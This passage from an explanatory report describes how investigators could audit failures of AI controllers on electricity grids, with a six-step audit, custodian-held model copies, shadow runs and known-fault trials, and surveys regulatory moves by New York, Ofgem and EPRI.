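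Laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, wouldn't cover a small network trained only to regulate voltage. They could apply if a European grid company used an agent like California's Genie that ran on a large language model. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate such a model and appoint outside experts to do it. But the office would check the developer's compliance or look for wider risks, and it might have no interest in why one agent approved two conflicting maintenance jobs.

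A grid company can avoid much of this uncertainty by having the purchase contract require the supplier to give any official investigator a working copy of the model. The company has more bargaining power before it signs than after an outage.

### An audit in six steps

In the hypothetical outage of April 2028, a frozen voltage reading led the controller to propose connecting a capacitor bank. An independent auditor could investigate the outage as follows.

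1. **Freeze the model and records.** The grid company switches to a fallback controller and copies the AI controller's model, settings, internal state and logs before anyone restarts or retrains it. The auditor keeps one copy. Restoring power comes first, so the company has to practise this beforehand. Otherwise staff may erase the logs during repairs, as at the Polish heat plant.
2. **Verify the versions.** The auditor compares the hash of the copied model with the hashes in the decision log, in the custodian's archive and on the grid company's approval form. If only the approval form differs, somebody probably installed a version that nobody had approved.
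3. **Reproduce the decision.** The auditor replays the recorded inputs and checks that the model again proposes the capacitor bank. A failure to reproduce the decision is itself a finding, and the auditor shouldn't use that replay to clear or blame anyone.
4. **Test the alternatives.** Before seeing any results, the auditor writes down which changes to test. One run gives the model the true reading of 416 kilovolts. If it still proposes the capacitor bank, the policy is faulty as well as the input. Other runs install the supplier's missing update or give the wind farm's protection device the correct limit.
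5. **Invite rebuttal.** Every party gets the draft and the evidence behind it, with perhaps 30 days to reply. A supplier that disputes a result can propose a test that would show it to be wrong, and the auditor runs that test on the same data. In the Spanish dispute, the companies instead published competing accounts.
6. **Publish what remains uncertain.** The auditor might report that the false reading led to the command, but that nobody can say whether an intruder froze the instrument. The report should name the missing logs and explain how they could have changed the conclusion.

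The order of the steps matters most at the beginning, because an auditor who replays the decision before checking which version of the model was running may spend weeks explaining the behaviour of the wrong one.

### Protecting secrets during an audit

Companies can give investigators access to the AI model and still protect trade secrets and the security of the grid. A neutral custodian can load the model onto a computer with no outside connection and calculate its hash while the investigators watch. The investigators can then enter any readings they like and see the resulting commands, but they can't take the model away. Limiting the number of runs makes it harder to use those commands to train an imitation.

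The supplier shouldn't host these tests. It would see every question the investigators asked and could prepare its defence before they had finished. A dishonest supplier could also run the tests on a different model.

Running the model won't show why it learned a bad policy. In the example, investigators would want to know how many sunny afternoons were in the training data. The custodian could search the data for cases with low demand and a voltage above 410 kilovolts, then give the investigators the count without releasing the data. If the supplier disputed the search terms, the investigators could run several versions of the search.

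The published report can explain a failure without listing the exact readings that would get past a safety check. FERC already shares sensitive details about energy infrastructure under nondisclosure agreements instead of publishing them. The parties should be able to ask for a passage to stay secret, but the investigator or a judge should decide, because a company could otherwise hide an embarrassing finding by calling it a security risk.

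### Checks before a controller gets authority

A failure is easier to investigate if engineers tested the controller thoroughly before it went into service, because their results show how it behaved on a healthy grid. Engineers can start with simulation, where a mistake harms nobody. EPRI Europe's *How Europe Is Preparing AI for Real World Grid Operations* describes three projects, AI-EFFECT, EnergyGuard and EnerTEF, that offer utilities shared facilities for testing AI. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, is also planning a controlled test environment. Its *AI technical sandbox consultation decision* (2026) reports that respondents wanted more rigorous requirements for AI that affects critical infrastructure or system-critical operations.

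The next check is a shadow run, in which the new controller receives live data alongside the existing one but its commands go only to a log. This exposes it to real instruments and weather, but the results can be badly misleading because its commands never affect the voltage it is reacting to.

Suppose the existing controller holds the voltage 2 kilovolts above its target, while a new controller runs alongside it without its commands being carried out. At each step, the new controller adjusts its previous command by 30 Mvar for each kilovolt of deviation. It measures the same 2 kilovolts every time, so its proposed command goes from −60 Mvar to −120, then −180, and reaches −600 after ten steps. With real authority on a normal grid, it would have removed nearly all of the deviation within a few steps, but someone reading the log would think it dangerous.

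The opposite mistake, missing a real fault, is worse. If this controller were actually controlling the voltage, it would cause growing swings when a lost line weakened the grid enough. Its shadow log would not show them, because the existing controller would still be holding the voltage steady. Engineers can avoid both mistakes by using the live data only to calculate the disturbance, then letting the new controller act on a simulated grid, as in a replay.

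Shadow runs are also short relative to how rarely dangerous conditions occur. By the rule of thumb used earlier for GE's alarm software, a controller that made no harmful proposals in 90 days could still make one every 30 days on average.

### Can investigators find a fault that somebody has hidden?

A known-fault trial tests the investigators rather than the controller. Engineers introduce a fault on a test grid, let the grid fail, and give the records to a team that doesn't know the cause. They might freeze an instrument's reading, swap two switch addresses, install a policy trained on too little data from sunny afternoons, or leave the controller alone and disconnect a reactor elsewhere. The trial should include missing logs and clocks that disagree, since real inquiries have both.

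Such a trial could also measure how much access helps investigators. The results below are invented and cover 40 hidden faults, divided equally among input, policy, execution and network faults.

| Evidence available | Right cause | Wrong cause | "Undetermined" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid measurements only | 14 | 18 | 8 |
| Measurements and decision logs | 25 | 6 | 9 |
| Measurements, logs and a working model | 33 | 3 | 4 |

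With grid measurements alone, the investigators name a cause for 32 of the 40 faults and are right 44% of the time. With the logs, 81% of the causes they name are right, rising to 92% with the model. A regulator deciding whether to demand the model could weigh the eight extra correct answers against the supplier's objections. But 40 faults are too few for a precise answer. The 95% range for the success rate across all 40 faults is about 68% to 91% with the model and about 47% to 76% with the logs but no model, so the ranges overlap. The organisers would need more faults, and they should rotate the teams so that the best one doesn't always have the most evidence.

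They should also report a separate score for each type of fault. If nine out of ten test failures came from the network, a team could score 90% by blaming the network every time. An answer of "undetermined" should earn some credit, because a wrong answer can lead a company to repair the wrong component and put the faulty controller back into service.

The closest published results come from Sun's simulated oscillations and from the tests in which language models read the logs of failed software agents. Neither measures how often a human team would find the cause when a learned controller fails on a grid. In the agent tests, inserted errors were often easier to find than natural ones, and the same could be true in a known-fault trial. Suppliers could reduce that risk by contributing faults they found by accident during development.

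### New York starts with an inventory

An auditor can preserve an AI model for examination only if someone knows it is in use. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry and ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their AI policies and procedures. The commission will compare those policies and procedures with commonly accepted governance frameworks. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* calls the inquiry an audit in a headline but reports no audit findings.

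WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) reports that the first filings were due within 60 days, by mid-November, and that utilities must then report twice a year. The commission plans to use the answers to decide what further rules it needs. Its definition of AI includes systems that only make predictions or recommendations, so it would cover a forecast like the one that misled Jim at the charging station. Utility Dive mentions uses such as predicting outages, inspecting equipment and analysing drone images of vegetation, none of which involves sending commands to the grid.

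The inventory would be more useful to a future investigator if it recorded each system's authority, its supplier, and the location of a saved copy of its model. The commission could add those fields before the next round of reports.

Other states have started more recently or asked for less. According to Mondaq, no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations as of August 2026, and only Arizona had opened an examination. It asked utilities how they used AI in forecasting, procurement and planning. In October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned the state's regulator for a review. The review would cover human oversight and outside suppliers as well as the AI systems themselves, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

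Britain has so far relied on voluntary measures. The exercise in Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) lets energy companies discuss a real or hypothetical use of AI with an independent expert panel, but taking part isn't regulatory approval. Ofgem's *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector* proposes good-practice guidance.

### What SAFERai.power has promised

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation that works with utilities, announced a more detailed scheme in August 2026. Its *SAFERai.power* page describes a risk framework, templates for evidence and an open-source assessment tool. For each important use of AI, a utility would keep a risk file that records the system's purpose, limitations, test results and incidents, and which changes should trigger a new assessment.

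Under the scheme, a supplier would document its product's version, intended use and testing, and the utility would separately document its own settings, permissions, training and monitoring. This division is sensible because a controller can pass every factory test and still receive a reading that has stopped updating at one substation. An investigator could also see which company had promised to check what.

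This was still a plan in 2026. EPRI expects to publish version 1.0 between 13 and 18 months into the project and the full toolkit in 2028. It plans pilot evaluations before then, but has reported no results on whether a completed risk file prevents failures or helps anyone explain them. The planned file doesn't include a preserved copy of the model, which an investigator would need for a replay.

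The project is also not independent of the industry. The American Public Power Association lists 28 founding members, most of them utilities, along with Microsoft, NVIDIA and NERC. Members pay $15,000 to $40,000 a year, depending on size, though EPRI says higher fees don't buy more influence. T&D World reports that the head of the national association of state utility regulators supports the project and said such collaboration could help establish best practices.

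Utilities and suppliers know where these systems tend to fail, so they are well placed to draft a template. They shouldn't also decide whether a controller that met the template caused an outage. NERC would be in an awkward position investigating that outage, because it would be examining a framework it had helped design.

### Will audits become paperwork?

New York's earlier audits give some support to people who expect audits to add paperwork and improve little. State law lets the Public Service Commission audit the management and operations of larger utilities every five years. Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Public Service Commission to audit NYSEG, Rochester Gas and Electric* (2023) reports that an audit begun in 2016 produced 81 recommendations for the two companies, and that the commission considered all of them implemented in March 2023. Within about two months, the commission was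 preparing another audit after customers complained of late and incorrect bills. According to Miller, the new audit alleged poor customer-service controls and failures to follow rules on reporting emergency response times. The earlier recommendations may have dealt with other problems, but completing all 81 didn't show that the companies were working well.

In *AI assurance* (2026), a call for views from the industry, the British energy regulator Ofgem accepts that governance frameworks may not give enough confidence in how AI performs in practice, and notes the lack of a shared understanding of what evidence would be sufficient. In the Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors' *Ofgem AI assurance call for input consultation response*, some auditors report that they are still trying to find out where their organisations use AI, including tools that staff adopted outside the official process.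 An audit based only on the official register would miss those tools.

Known-fault trials are a partial answer, because a company can't pass one just by completing paperwork. If investigators can't identify a frozen instrument from the controller's records, those records are inadequate, even if the risk file looks complete. The grid company can then add the missing fields before a real outage.

Staffing is a harder problem because an audit team needs people who understand voltage control and protection devices as well as people who can replay a neural network, and suppliers and grid companies compete for the same specialists. Ofgem asks companies what skills they need and where the main gaps are, which suggests that it doesn't yet fully know. EPRI expects each member of SAFERai.power to contribute about 80 hours of specialist time. For 28 members, that is about 2,240 hours, slightly more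 than one person's full-time work for a year, although EPRI's own staff will do much of the work.

Few regulators could justify a full investigation team for failures that may be years apart. Several regulators could share a team, with standing agreements that let it enter a control room and open a custodian's archive on the day of an outage. Between outages, the team could run known-fault trials, which would keep its members in practice and show whether they were good enough to rely on.
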